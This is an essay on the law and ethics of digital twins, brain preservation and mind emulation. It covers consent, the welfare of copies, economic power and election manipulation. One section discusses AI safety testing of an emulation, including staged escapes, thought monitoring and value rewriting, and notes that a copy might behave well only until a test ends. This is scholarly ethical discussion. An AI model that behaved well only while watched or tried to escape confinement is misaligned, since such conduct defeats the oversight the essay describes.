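The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is the broadest protection for living people. It covers any information about someone who can be identified, so it should cover a digital twin that bears a real person's name. People can withdraw their consent and can often have their data erased. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, although member countries may, and France lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data after they die.

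In the United States, much depends on the state. At least four have laws that specifically protect neural data:

| State | In force | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Requires consent, but only for data used to identify people |
| California | 2025 | Lets consumers limit how companies use it |
| Montana | 2025 | Adds it to the state's genetic privacy law |
| Connecticut | 2026 | Treats it as sensitive, so companies need consent |

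Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and Girardi sued over what Emotiv did with his recordings. The company argued that he had accepted its terms and that it had anonymized the data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi, ordering Emotiv to delete his data and holding that research required his specific consent. Under that reasoning, a company that wanted to train AI on recordings from its implants would need more than a general privacy policy.

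UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and prevent employers from using the technology coercively. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on whether and how governments carry it out.

Another group of laws protects people's likenesses. Tennessee has protected voices against AI imitation since 2024. In California, a contract that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica can be invalid if it doesn't describe the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union. California also restricts replicas of performers and celebrities who have died.

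Several of the most troubling cases still fall through:

| Case | Closest protection | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A survey twin with no face or voice | Likeness laws | They mostly protect how people look and sound |
| A chatbot of an ordinary dead person | GDPR and likeness laws | The GDPR covers the living, and many likeness laws cover people with commercial value |
| A map of a dead person's brain | Neural-data laws | They cover measurements of activity, and dead tissue has none |
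| A broken promise of revival | Contract law | The client is dead, and the failure may take centuries to show |
| An implant whose maker has closed | Device regulation | No company remains to carry out its duties |

California law protects a few minutes of scalp recordings from a living person as neural data, but it probably wouldn't protect a complete map of her brain after death, even though the map might hold everything she ever remembered. Legislators could close this gap by covering the brain's structure as well as its activity and by extending protection beyond death.

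### How much should competent adults be free to risk?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may not interfere with adults merely for their own good. Adults may already refuse treatment that would save their lives, or join a trial that will probably not help them. A terminally ill person who chooses Nectome may give up only a few weeks of life and some money, for a small chance at something they want very much. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 58% of doctors agreed that helping such a patient could be compassionate care, and 20% disagreed.

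In the same survey, 44% of the doctors thought it should be legal to start preservation once the patient was unconscious but before the heart had stopped, and 29% thought it shouldn't. Supporters can fairly say that waiting for the heart to stop harms the patient's brain without saving the patient's life. But changing the law would let a private company perform surgery that kills its own customer, so the change would need stronger safeguards than Oregon has now.

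The opposing view is that some agreements are invalid however sincerely a person makes them, for example because the person misunderstands what they are agreeing to. Patients in medical trials often believe the research is designed to treat them, even after researchers have explained that it isn't. Nectome's clients are especially prone to this mistake, because they formally donate their bodies to science while hoping to be rescued.

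Mill denied that people could validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. A contract that let any future owner run, edit and sell a person's emulation would be very similar, except that the copy would lose its freedom instead of the person who signed. Courts should refuse to enforce such a contract even if that person had understood every word.

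A competent adult should be able to choose preservation after a lawful assisted death. The main condition should be that they would want to die at that time even if preservation weren't available. An independent doctor could ask about this before the client pays anything. For digital twins and implants, companies treating a vague agreement, or none, as permission is a greater danger than people taking foolish risks.

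Some of the disagreement could be tested. Researchers could interview Nectome's clients shortly after they sign and ask what the company has shown in humans, what it has shown only in animals, and how likely they think revival is. If most clients gave badly wrong answers, the consent process would be failing. Oregon could also record how long before their expected deaths patients take the drugs, and compare preservation clients with others who have similar illnesses. If preservation clients consistently died much earlier, the fear of enticement would look justified.

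A company that builds digital twins of its panel members could test whether they understood what they had consented to. It could show a random half of the panel the questions that clients had asked their twins, along with the answers, and give the other half only the usual privacy policy. If many more people in the first group asked to leave, the policy had not told panel members what they were agreeing to.

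## What is owed to the copy

Even if the original person fully understood the contract, it is the copy that the company will test, pause, edit and perhaps delete. Some philosophers therefore start with the copy's interests and ask how it may be treated before considering its potential benefits to medicine or AI safety.

### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg, who now advises Eon, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he once realised, while shutting down his office computer for the evening, that he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

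Sandberg (2014) proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* that, because nobody can prove whether software suffers, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Good evidence could overturn this assumption.

Animals will be emulated before humans. Sandberg argues that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He suggests giving the emulation virtual painkillers or leaving out its pain system. But a mouse that felt no pain or fear would no longer behave like a real one. Scientists also usually teach flies to avoid a smell by giving them electric shocks, so tests of whether a copy is faithful are among the experiments most likely to hurt it.

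The rule gives an emulated animal the same treatment as a real one, which sometimes means little protection. Laboratories kill millions of mice a year, and hardly any country's research laws cover flies. MacSurfer gives another reason to be careful with a software rat, which is that people will need the practice before they emulate humans.

*The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, argues that Eon's fly has made digital suffering measurable. Scientists can measure activity in an emulated pain circuit, but that activity is evidence of suffering only if the emulation feels anything. There is good reason to doubt that Eon's fly does, because the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and separate software moves its legs. The possibility of suffering would be much harder to dismiss in a working mouse emulation.

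Sandberg also expects flawed scans to produce some brain-damaged human emulations. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a living person with the same damage die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Developers could end up with many such "patients", who would need a lot of computing and have no realistic hope of a cure. At the central estimate, running each one would cost $350 million a year.

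The duty may not be absolute, since doctors stop treating some patients who cannot recover. Developers could also save a damaged emulation and pause it until somebody learned how to repair it, which no doctor can do for a patient.

### Could an emulation feel anything?

People who expect emulations to be conscious usually believe that a mind depends on how the parts of a brain work together, whatever they are made of. Tyler Bancroft, quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022), argues that brain cells obey the laws of physics, that mathematics can describe them to any precision, and that computers can solve the equations, so we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious.

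But a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain might not be conscious. Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about* tries to answer this objection with a thought experiment. If, while you were unconscious, surgeons replaced your neurons with artificial ones that did the same job, you would wake up unable to tell the difference. The material therefore doesn't seem to matter.

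Opponents can reply that you would say nothing had changed even if your experience had vanished, because the new neurons would produce the same words. Eric Mandelbaum, whom Chomanski also cites, suggests that consciousness may depend on how real neurons pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might need detail far below the level of the cell. Others, such as proponents of integrated information theory, think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. The parts of a chip don't affect one another the way neurons do, even when the chip is simulating a brain.

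Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite two surveys. In one, 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In the other, 67% of consciousness researchers thought machines could be conscious and 12% did not. The questions were about AI and machines in general, and an emulation would be much more like a brain than most machines are.

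Sandberg hopes that a human emulation will help to settle the matter, because researchers could ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would be weak evidence, because a faithful copy of someone who believed they were conscious would say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything. No experiment yet proposed would show whether software can feel at all, but researchers could compare the emulation's activity with that of people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthetic. If it looked like an anaesthetised patient's, or like one long seizure, they would have some reason to relax the rule.

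The rule is meant to apply even if we don't know whether the copy is conscious, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Being kind to an unfeeling program wastes money and rules out some experiments, but being cruel to a conscious one could mean torturing a person. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that an emulated human has interests like ours below 1%. Even 1% is a high risk by ordinary standards, since no airline could operate with that chance of seriously harming each passenger.

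Caution about emulations can also cause harm. A laboratory that must choose between experimenting on a living mouse and an emulated one should normally choose the emulation, because the living mouse almost certainly suffers and the emulation only might. If the laboratory treated the two as exactly equal, it would lose one of the best reasons for emulating animals.

The rule doesn't apply to digital twins. A twin doesn't reproduce the original's brain, so the original's ability to suffer is no evidence that the twin can. Whether the language model behind the twin has feelings of its own is a separate question.

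### The copy's consent

If a copy is the same person as the original, it should be able to leave an experiment whenever it likes, as living volunteers can. This conflicts with the simplest view, that the original's agreement binds the copy because they are the same person. People do often bind their future selves, for example by taking out a mortgage, and the copy would remember signing. But agreeing to take part in an experiment does not oblige living volunteers to stay.

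The argument is also harder to apply when there are several copies. Sandberg asks whether a contract would apply to both copies of someone who had signed it. If the original agreed to one dangerous experiment and the company makes ten copies, the agreement doesn't determine which of them has to take part.

Alternatively, the developers could ask the copy when it wakes, which is better because the copy knows things the original could only guess at, such as what it is like to have no body. But it would be answering people who control everything it needs. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability: you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, you can get it only from them, and they can withhold it as they please. A copy would depend in this way on its developers for its surroundings, its companions and its continued existence.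 Small children are nearly as dependent, but they become less so as they grow up.

The developers could also keep asking until they got the answer they wanted. Suppose a copy has a 10% chance of agreeing to a painful experiment, depending on its mood and how they put the question. If they restart it from the same saved point and try up to 20 times, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one yes is:

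1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If developers could reset a copy that refused and ask it again, the version that said yes would believe it had been asked only once. Developers should therefore have to accept the first answer, and they must not delete a copy for refusing, or it has no real choice.

Some versions will be too damaged to say whether they consent to experiments, and it seems right that the original cannot agree for them in advance. Medical researchers can generally study people who cannot consent only if the study might help them or carries very little risk, and an advance agreement to experiments would protect the company rather than the copy. But an original can reasonably decide in advance when the developers should stop. Many people sign documents refusing life support if they have no hope of recovery, and an original could similarly protect copies by asking the developers to pause any that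 are in constant distress.

No copy can agree to its own creation. Chomanski thinks creating someone so vulnerable to others may still be acceptable, depending on how those others are likely to treat them. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but also gives one man a device that can alter the child's personality or kill the child. It would be permissible for the man to accept in a world where everybody acts justly, but clearly not in a world of sadists.

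Real people fall in between, so Chomanski looks to institutions for protection and prefers several competing ones to a single authority. By his definition, a copy would be less vulnerable if it could move to another company's computers. Allowing such moves would also give thieves more computers to attack.

### Emma the emulation

Bradley and Saad tell a story, set in 2080, about a company called OpenMind that must make an emulation safe before selling its services. The company creates the emulation, Emma, by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person. At first her mind is incoherent, and engineers adjust it by trial and error. After several million years of simulated brain activity, she is in something like a dream or psychosis, and after another million or so she can think clearly.

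Safety rules then require the engineers to test Emma. They let her believe she has escaped, then offer her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her mind and try again. They make her feel fear whenever she has a dangerous thought, until such thoughts stop. She is most productive at office work when she thinks she has just had a nap and a nice holiday, so they keep putting her back in that state.

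Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this treatment wrongs her. Three are creating her for such a life at all, making her work without fair terms, and denying her any political say. The other seven come directly from efforts to make her safe:

| Safety measure | What OpenMind wants to prevent | What it would mean for a human subject |
|---|---|---|
| Staged escapes | Good behaviour only under supervision | Systematic deception |
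| Reading her thoughts | Secret plans | Constant surveillance |
| Rewriting beliefs and values | Dangerous aims | Brainwashing |
| Staged bereavement and betrayal | Values that collapse under stress | Deliberate suffering |
| Secure computers | Escape | Imprisonment without a crime |
| Limits on her abilities | Too much power | Stunted development |
| Deleting failed versions | Keeping a dangerous or useless mind | Killing |

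Most of the obvious remedies fall short. The engineers might miss Emma's pain if they watched for the brain states that go with pain in humans, because during much of the process her brain is unlike any human's. To make her glad to serve, they would have to reshape her mind before she could agree to it. Giving her happy years afterwards would do nothing for the earlier versions they had deleted. Saying that a rival would treat its emulations worse would not excuse OpenMind, because every rival could say the same.

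The story is deliberately extreme, and Bradley and Saad don't offer it as a prediction. Emma lives through about ten million years in the last round of testing before her first customers. Even at $8,000 an hour, the low end of the central estimate for a detailed copy, that would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times the world's annual economic output. A good copy of one person should also start out coherent, with values that friends would recognise, so its developers would have much less to adjust.

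Testers would still need to deceive the copy, because if it recognised a safety test it could behave well until the test was over. Bradley and Saad doubt that a mind that must be deceived so thoroughly could ever give informed consent.

A copy of a willing person might consent to being deceived in tests. Patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo, and some police forces secretly test whether their officers will hand in lost money. A copy could agree to a limited number of staged situations over a fixed period, with a full explanation afterwards. It could also rule some out, such as false news that its child had died, but then nobody would know how it would react to real news of that kind.

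Researchers could try this arrangement on living people first. Volunteers could agree in general terms to staged temptations, spend several weeks in isolation, and then say whether they felt wronged and would do it again. If most felt betrayed, a copy's advance agreement would do very little to justify the arrangement.

Confining a copy resembles quarantining a person. Health authorities may isolate an innocent person with a dangerous infection if the isolation is short, comfortable and open to appeal. But developers would have created both the copy and the danger, so they would owe the copy more than a health authority owes a patient whose infection it didn't cause. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) similarly concludes that we would probably owe more to an AI with a human-grade mind than to a human stranger.

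Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest halting work on more advanced AI and emulations worldwide until there is a plan for safety and fair treatment, though they admit this may be unrealistic. Governments could instead ban the designs most likely to be conscious or dangerous, pay for research on consciousness, or give some systems legal protection.

Another proposal is a tax calculated by multiplying how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests by how badly its treatment would wrong it if it had them. A company would pay nothing if it treated an emulated person well and a lot if it treated that person cruelly. But a rich enough company might be willing to pay, so the worst treatment would still need to be banned.

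### Do ten identical copies count ten times?

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that a 21-year-old called Alice is dying with her brain intact. Programmers can scan it and let her live out her life in a simulated world that has no contact with ours. They can run Alice's life N times, identically each time, or scan N different dying people and run one life for each. If every life has value V, both choices are worth N × V. Repeating Alice's life would be cheaper because it takes only one scan.

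Many people would still rather save N different people. Kent separates two reasons they might give, which are that repeating Alice's life might be worth less than adding a new one, or that it might add nothing. The second, more extreme view makes some sense if a mind is only a pattern of information processing, because the same pattern in two places might then produce a single set of experiences. It is hard even to count how many times a computer is running a program, since you could imagine splitting every wire in two and calling the result two computers. And if an exact repeat adds nothing, a repeat in which Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red can't add much.

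Kent leaves open whether identical copies count separately, although he finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less good than one with a billion different people. His example concerns good lives. Applying the extreme view, that identical copies count only once, to bad lives would be dangerous, because a company could torture a thousand identical copies and claim to have done no more harm than by torturing one. If we are cautious about whether a copy suffers, we should also be cautious about how many copies are suffering, and count each of them.

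Copies would start having different experiences almost immediately, because a company that runs ten copies usually wants ten different pieces of work. After a year they would be ten different people who remember the same childhood. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that, with enough hardware, software can be copied quickly, easily and exactly, so our obligations could grow very fast.

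### Deleting a copy and pausing it

Whether deleting one of ten copies is killing depends mainly on how long it has lived apart from the others. If two computers run the same copy in sync to catch errors, switching one off destroys no memories or plans. Deleting a copy an hour after it has split from the others destroys an hour of experience, much as a sedative can stop a patient remembering an operation. Sandberg calls losses like this "partial deaths" and says they do not seem as bad as ordinary ones. But a copy that has spent a year making friends and learning a trade is a person whom no other copy can replace. Deleting it would be killing, even if the other nine shared its memories from before the split.

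The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work Kent discusses, would find the one-hour case less frightening than most people would. He argued that being replaced by two duplicates is about as good as ordinary survival, because someone would carry on your memories and intentions. A copy that disagreed with him might still be terrified of deletion, and its fear would be a harm in itself. The developers should therefore ask the copy before deleting it.

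Small losses can also add up. A company could restart a copy from the same morning every day, deleting only one day's memories each time. After a year, the copy would have worked 365 days but would never have remembered more than one day of life as an emulation.

Pausing a copy is much safer than deleting it, because a saved copy keeps everything it had. It would still miss years with its family, who would keep aging. Storing all of a human copy's synapses takes about 3.5 petabytes, which would cost about $840,000 a year at an ordinary cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month. Running a copy that kept every synapse would cost $770 million a year, roughly a thousand times as much.

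Bradley and Saad ask what would stop someone from eventually deleting the backups. One answer is a protected fund. If it earned 2% a year above inflation, it would need about $42 million to pay for storage indefinitely, six times what Eon plans to charge its first customers. Cheaper archive storage would greatly reduce that amount, but a company that promised never to delete anyone should show how it would pay for the storage.

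### Protections that would cost little now

Nobody has emulated a mammal yet, so laboratories could adopt some protections before any emulated mammal could be hurt. The university committees that already review experiments on live animals could also review experiments on emulated mammals, and ask researchers to block pain unless the experiment depends on it.

Laboratories could also save emulated mammals instead of deleting them. A mouse has far fewer synapses than a person, so its emulation would take up only about five terabytes, which would cost around $1,200 a year to store at the same cloud price. If scientists later learned that the mice had been conscious, they could at least try to give them a better life.

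If developers waited until emulated mice, and preferably monkeys, stayed healthy for months, they would delay the first human emulation but probably create far fewer damaged people.

Companies that take money from people who plan to be copied could promise in the contract that each copy may refuse experiments, that its first answer counts, and that the company will do no more than pause it for refusing. The customer could also set a maximum number of copies and say when to pause a damaged one. Nectome already records its clients' wishes about uploading, so adding these terms would mostly take lawyers' time.

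An independent advocate could watch over the copy and have the power to stop an experiment. Bradley and Saad warn that a welfare officer inside one company couldn't protect Emma everywhere she was sold, but an advocate could still prevent much harm in the laboratory. The copy couldn't enforce these promises itself, because courts don't treat software as a person, so the contract should give the advocate the right to sue.

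## Who gains power from copies, twins and enhancement

A good contract can protect a copy from its developers, but it doesn't protect the people who compete with the copy or live under its owner's power. Emulations could give an owner skilled, loyal staff in numbers no employer has ever had. Digital twins and brain implants could also shift power, probably sooner, because both already exist.

### One worker, copied many times

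In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. A lender offers to pay for a computer to run a second copy of her, which will repay the loan from its earnings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. She and the lender can repeat the deal as long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs. Each new copy pushes wages down, until they settle near the lowest pay that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her, and many of the others have lost their jobs.

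A few people willing to copy themselves would be enough to produce much the same result, even if most people refused. Hanson expects investors to seek out and lend to capable people with "extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay.

Hanson later gave Gizmodo a rule for where wages would end up:

wage = cost of running the copy + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + whatever it takes to attract a second competitor

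Training costs give a big advantage to whoever already has many copies, because each copy helps to cover them. Suppose it costs $10 million to train an emulated lawyer, and each copy works for 5,000 hours. A firm with one copy has to earn back $2,000 an hour for the training, while a firm with 10,000 copies has to earn back 20 cents. If running a copy costs $30 an hour, the large firm can charge little more than that, and a newcomer with an equally good lawyer can't compete until it has made thousands of copies too.

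Hanson is optimistic because he expects total wealth to grow, so people who owned shares in the firms that lend to emulations could stop working and still get richer. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins while emulations work most of the time for little more than their running costs. According to Econlib (2016), even Hanson makes the future sound too grim, because robots would dominate humans only the way ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

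This is the best reply to the fear of mass poverty, but it depends on who owns the shares. Hanson's example assumes that most people hold about the same mix of assets, including shares in those firms. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares. Someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose the value of that asset and get nothing in return. The people who run the economy and the police can also decide to take shares from their owners.

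### Groups of copies that act as one

Copies of one person might be able to cooperate far better than ordinary employees do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that they could form groups whose members would willingly die for the group:

1. A company saves a copy when it is rested, trained and at its most productive.
2. Whenever a short task comes up, the company starts a fresh copy from that saved state and deletes it when the task is done.
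3. This could multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour or so, but copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape.
4. Copies that cared more about the group would accept deletion. The company could test their loyalty thoroughly beforehand, and would delete each copy before its values had time to change.
5. Once competition has driven wages down to running costs, even a modest advantage lets these groups outbid everyone else for computers.
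6. They therefore come to make up most of the emulated population.

The political risk is more frightening. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and Shulman suggests there might be a copy to watch each of the other residents. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers copied from one saved state would probably all obey or all refuse.

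Shulman points out that the same loyalty could serve good ends. Copies could enforce a liberal constitution, or two hostile countries could form joint inspection teams, with copies from each side, to check that neither was building forbidden weapons. After each inspection, the teams would go back to their saved states and forget any other secrets they had seen.

Hanson's reply, Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, is the strongest objection. Hanson argues that teams and firms often share values but nations do so much less, which suggests that agreement gets harder as groups grow. Copies doing different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them back into one mind. A company that kept restarting one all-purpose copy would lose to rivals whose copies had specialised. Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits. For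 example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer cover its own costs.

I'd expect this objection to hold better for business than for government.

A company has to keep up with its rivals, but a ruler who mainly wants to stay in power may accept a police force that is slow to learn. However, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes a serious weakness in a force of identical copies. An enemy who obtained one copy could practise manipulating it until something worked, then use the same trick on all the others.

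Researchers could test part of the disagreement with existing AI systems, since developers already run many identical copies of one model. They could give long projects to teams of identical copies, teams of specialised copies, and teams of different models. If the teams of identical copies fell behind as the projects grew, Hanson's objection would look stronger, although people might not behave like language models.

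### Expensive copies and cheap ones

The estimates of what a copy would cost to run, from about $30 to tens of thousands of dollars an hour, lead to very different societies:

| | Expensive copies | Cheap copies |
|---|---|---|
| Who could run them | Governments and owners of the largest data centres | Many ordinary companies |
| Likely work | A few jobs that need one particular person | Most office work |
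| Effect on other people's wages | Small | A fall towards the copies' running costs |
| Main danger | A few owners control all the copies | Copies outnumber everyone else |
| Inspection | A small number of very large sites | Far too many sites to watch closely |

Expensive copies would not replace a lawyer who charges $200 an hour, and they might even raise some people's pay. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* finds that while intelligent machines are expensive, they do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Wages can fall later, when machines are cheap enough to do most jobs. Even a few dozen expensive copies could matter a great deal if they were of a brilliant weapons designer, or of the one general a president trusts.

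If copies needed little computing power to run, they would be harder for any one company to monopolise, but their numbers could grow very quickly. In the forecast behind the earlier estimates, the world's AI computing power grows two and a half times in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate, which is doubtful, and all of it went to such copies, they would outnumber living people after about nine years. At the central estimate of the computing power each copy needs, it would take about 17 years.

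### Whoever owns the computer

An emulated person would usually run on a computer that someone else owns. The owner could pause the emulation, search its memories, edit it or raise its rent. This is more power than a landlord has over a living tenant, because the owner controls the hardware the emulated person needs to think.

Suppose a copy earns $50 an hour and costs $30 an hour to run. If it can move to another company's computers, competition should keep its rent near $30, and it can save the rest. If it can't move, the company that runs it can charge the full $50, so the copy will never own anything, even though it has a salary and a bank account on paper. American mining companies once took back wages in a similar way from workers who lived in company houses and bought their food at the company store.

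A right to move would solve much of this, but investors would object because a company that had spent $10 million training a copy would lose its money if the copy left the next day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may need to limit how far digital minds can sell their valuable skills, since otherwise nobody would pay to train them. A fixed debt that the copy could pay off would be fairer than a permanent ban on leaving.

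The owner can also learn what the copy thinks without understanding its brain, by starting a duplicate, pressuring it until it talks, and then deleting it. The original copy never finds out. This would make a secret ballot impossible, because the owner could ask the duplicate how it planned to vote and then pause the original until after the election.

People already trust hospitals and airlines with their lives, so dependence alone doesn't make someone a slave. The law protects patients and passengers fairly well, partly because relatives, staff and journalists can see when something goes wrong. But outsiders can't see what happens to a copy on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to inspect any hardware that could run digital minds, through something like child protection services.

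That would give governments an alarming power to look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would search the machine, report any crimes and forget everything else. All sides would have to be able to check its code, because a government that could secretly change the inspector would gain more power than the owners had lost.

Hanson expects that many copies would prefer to live in robot bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. This would protect a copy from thieves but do little to protect it from the company that built the skull.

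### Votes for people who can copy themselves

If emulations can vote, a rich person could change the result of an election by copying himself. In a town where one candidate for mayor leads another by 5,200 votes to 4,800, a supporter of the losing candidate would need only 401 copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds.

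*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that people who copy themselves could be required to share one vote with their copies. Someone who made 99 copies would then have a hundredth of a vote, and so would each copy. This rule removes the reason to make copies before an election. It becomes unfair later, because a copy that has lived apart for twenty years has its own work, friends and opinions, but still has only a hundredth of a vote.

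Giving copies no vote would be simpler but much worse, because it would create a large class of people who work and pay taxes but have no say in the laws that govern them. Hanson thinks that groups who live and trade among everyone else rarely revolt, and that groups kept apart revolt more often. He therefore warns against treating emulations as property.

Welfare payments raise a similar problem. Suppose a country of 10 million people spends $100 billion a year on a basic income, or $10,000 each. If 90 million copies become eligible, the same budget provides $1,000 each, far too little for a human to live on. But neither amount would support even a cheap copy, which at $30 an hour would cost about $260,000 a year to run. Copies would have to become hundreds of times cheaper to live on the $1,000. Copies with jobs or rich backers could affect elections much sooner.

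### Choosing the first person

Hanson expects the first person to become an emulation to have an enormous advantage if scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing emulation. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then do nearly all the work. The difference in cost would probably be that large, since the estimates given earlier put a scan at billions of dollars and another copy at only the cost of running it.

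Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a way to choose that person. They believe emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, which is much too confident, but the choice would matter even if they are wrong. They looked at how institutions had picked astronauts, judges and DNA donors, and arrived at these criteria:

- The candidates must be volunteers aged 21 to 65, from as many countries as possible.
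- They should be happy, friendly and charitable, and care more about other people's welfare than about power.
- They should be good at finding new problems as well as solving known ones.
- Nobody may apply who has a serious brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime, or a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.
- The project's staff and their close relatives may not apply either, because they might feel pressure to volunteer.

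Candidates would first fill in an application and write a short essay. Those who passed would take a long series of personality tests, made deliberately tedious to discourage anyone who wasn't serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at the same time, so that if one emulation went wrong, it would not be the only one. This is sensible, because a group could notice when one member started to change, and no member would begin with a monopoly. But people from one small profession tend to have similar opinions and the same friends, so they might also make the same serious mistake. A group that included a nurse, a judge and a trade unionist might watch one another better.

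The proposal is weakest on who makes the choice. Feygin and colleagues hope humanity will decide together, but they advise against a popular election and describe a process that the research team runs. The staff can't apply, but they could still pick someone who shares their views. The tests are also flawed, because an ambitious person who wanted the power would willingly take them and pretend to be kind.

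In practice, money and law may determine who is emulated first, before any committee meets to choose, and neither selects for good character. Eon plans to start with terminal patients and early adopters who can pay $7 million. Hanson thought the first emulations might be of people in cryonic storage, if permission to dissect their brains was easier to get.

A better arrangement would give the final decision to a panel from outside the project. Some of its members would be drawn by lot from several countries, and it could reject every candidate. Researchers could test the selection methods now on people who are about to gain authority, such as new police chiefs or chief executives. If the tests and the shared house couldn't predict who later abused that authority, nobody should rely on them to choose an emulation.

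### Testing messages on a simulated public

Digital twins give power to the people who ask them questions. In an interview for Latent Space's *Simulation*, Park of Simile says that most decision-makers care less about predicting the future than about asking "how can we shape the future?" He gives the harmless example of a company that learns its sales will fall and wants to know what it can do about it. A political party or a government could also ask what it can do about its critics.

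Park thinks perhaps the most important of Simile's data comes from randomised experiments, some of which involve real purchases, because they show what causes people to change their behaviour. That is also the information a manipulator would want most. Simile's customers can choose a group, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties, and test different options on that group's twins.

A campaign could use such a tool to write thousands of versions of a message, test them on digital twins of each group of voters, and send the versions that worked best to real people in that group. At the earlier estimate of about 30 cents an answer, testing 10,000 messages on 1,000 twins each would cost about $3 million. Park says the people Simile recruits consent and receive incentives, but the voters who get the messages may never have heard of Simile.

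The evidence so far falls well short of the ambition to simulate everyone on Earth. Twins have predicted many survey answers but did poorly at predicting choices about real money. The main studies also don't show that a message chosen using twins persuades people better than one chosen by an experienced campaigner. Testing thousands of messages on twins could even lead to a worse choice, because the top-scoring message might be the one that benefits most from errors in the twins' predictions.

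Voters are also harder to persuade than campaigns claim. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, boasted about its psychological targeting, but British regulators later found that it had mostly used common methods.

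Still, small effects can matter when millions of people see a message. In 2010 Facebook showed 61 million American users a reminder to vote, usually with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that about 340,000 more people voted because of it. In 2020, about 43,000 votes in three states decided the American presidential election.

The greatest danger would come from a company with both the twins and a platform where real people read the messages. It could see which predictions failed, correct the twins and try again the next day. A firm that only sells forecasts has far fewer chances to learn.

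Twins could also weaken people's influence without persuading anybody. Politicians who can ask a simulated public at any time may stop holding meetings and paying for polls. People whose twins are inaccurate would then have no way to make their real views known. In the Columbia tests, twins tended to be less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

An independent group could test how well twins help to steer people. It could take a harmless goal, such as getting more people to book a flu vaccination, and randomly assign people to receive messages chosen using twins, by experts, or through an ordinary trial on a few hundred people. If the messages chosen using twins led to clearly more bookings, and the advantage held on new subjects, governments would have good reason to restrict the use of twins in elections.

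### Enhancement and the people who go without

If brain implants ever make healthy people more capable, the first buyers will probably be rich. They could use the advantage to earn more, pay for the next upgrade and give their children the same start. The usual reply is that new technology starts out expensive and then gets cheap. The record is mixed:

| Technology | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
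| Mobile phone | About $4,000 in 1984 | Billions of users, with basic models under $50 |
| Reading a human genome | About $95 million in 2001 | About $500 by 2022 |
| Internet access | Mostly universities and governments in the 1980s | About six billion users in 2025, but more than two billion people still offline |
| Cochlear implant | First American approval in 1984 | By most estimates, fewer than one in ten American adults who could benefit has one |

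The cochlear implant, which restores some hearing by stimulating a nerve, is the closest comparison. It also needs surgery, specialists and years of support, and these don't get cheaper the way chips do. An interface that works from outside the skull could become cheap and widespread, as phones did, which is a good reason to prefer Merge's approach if it succeeds.

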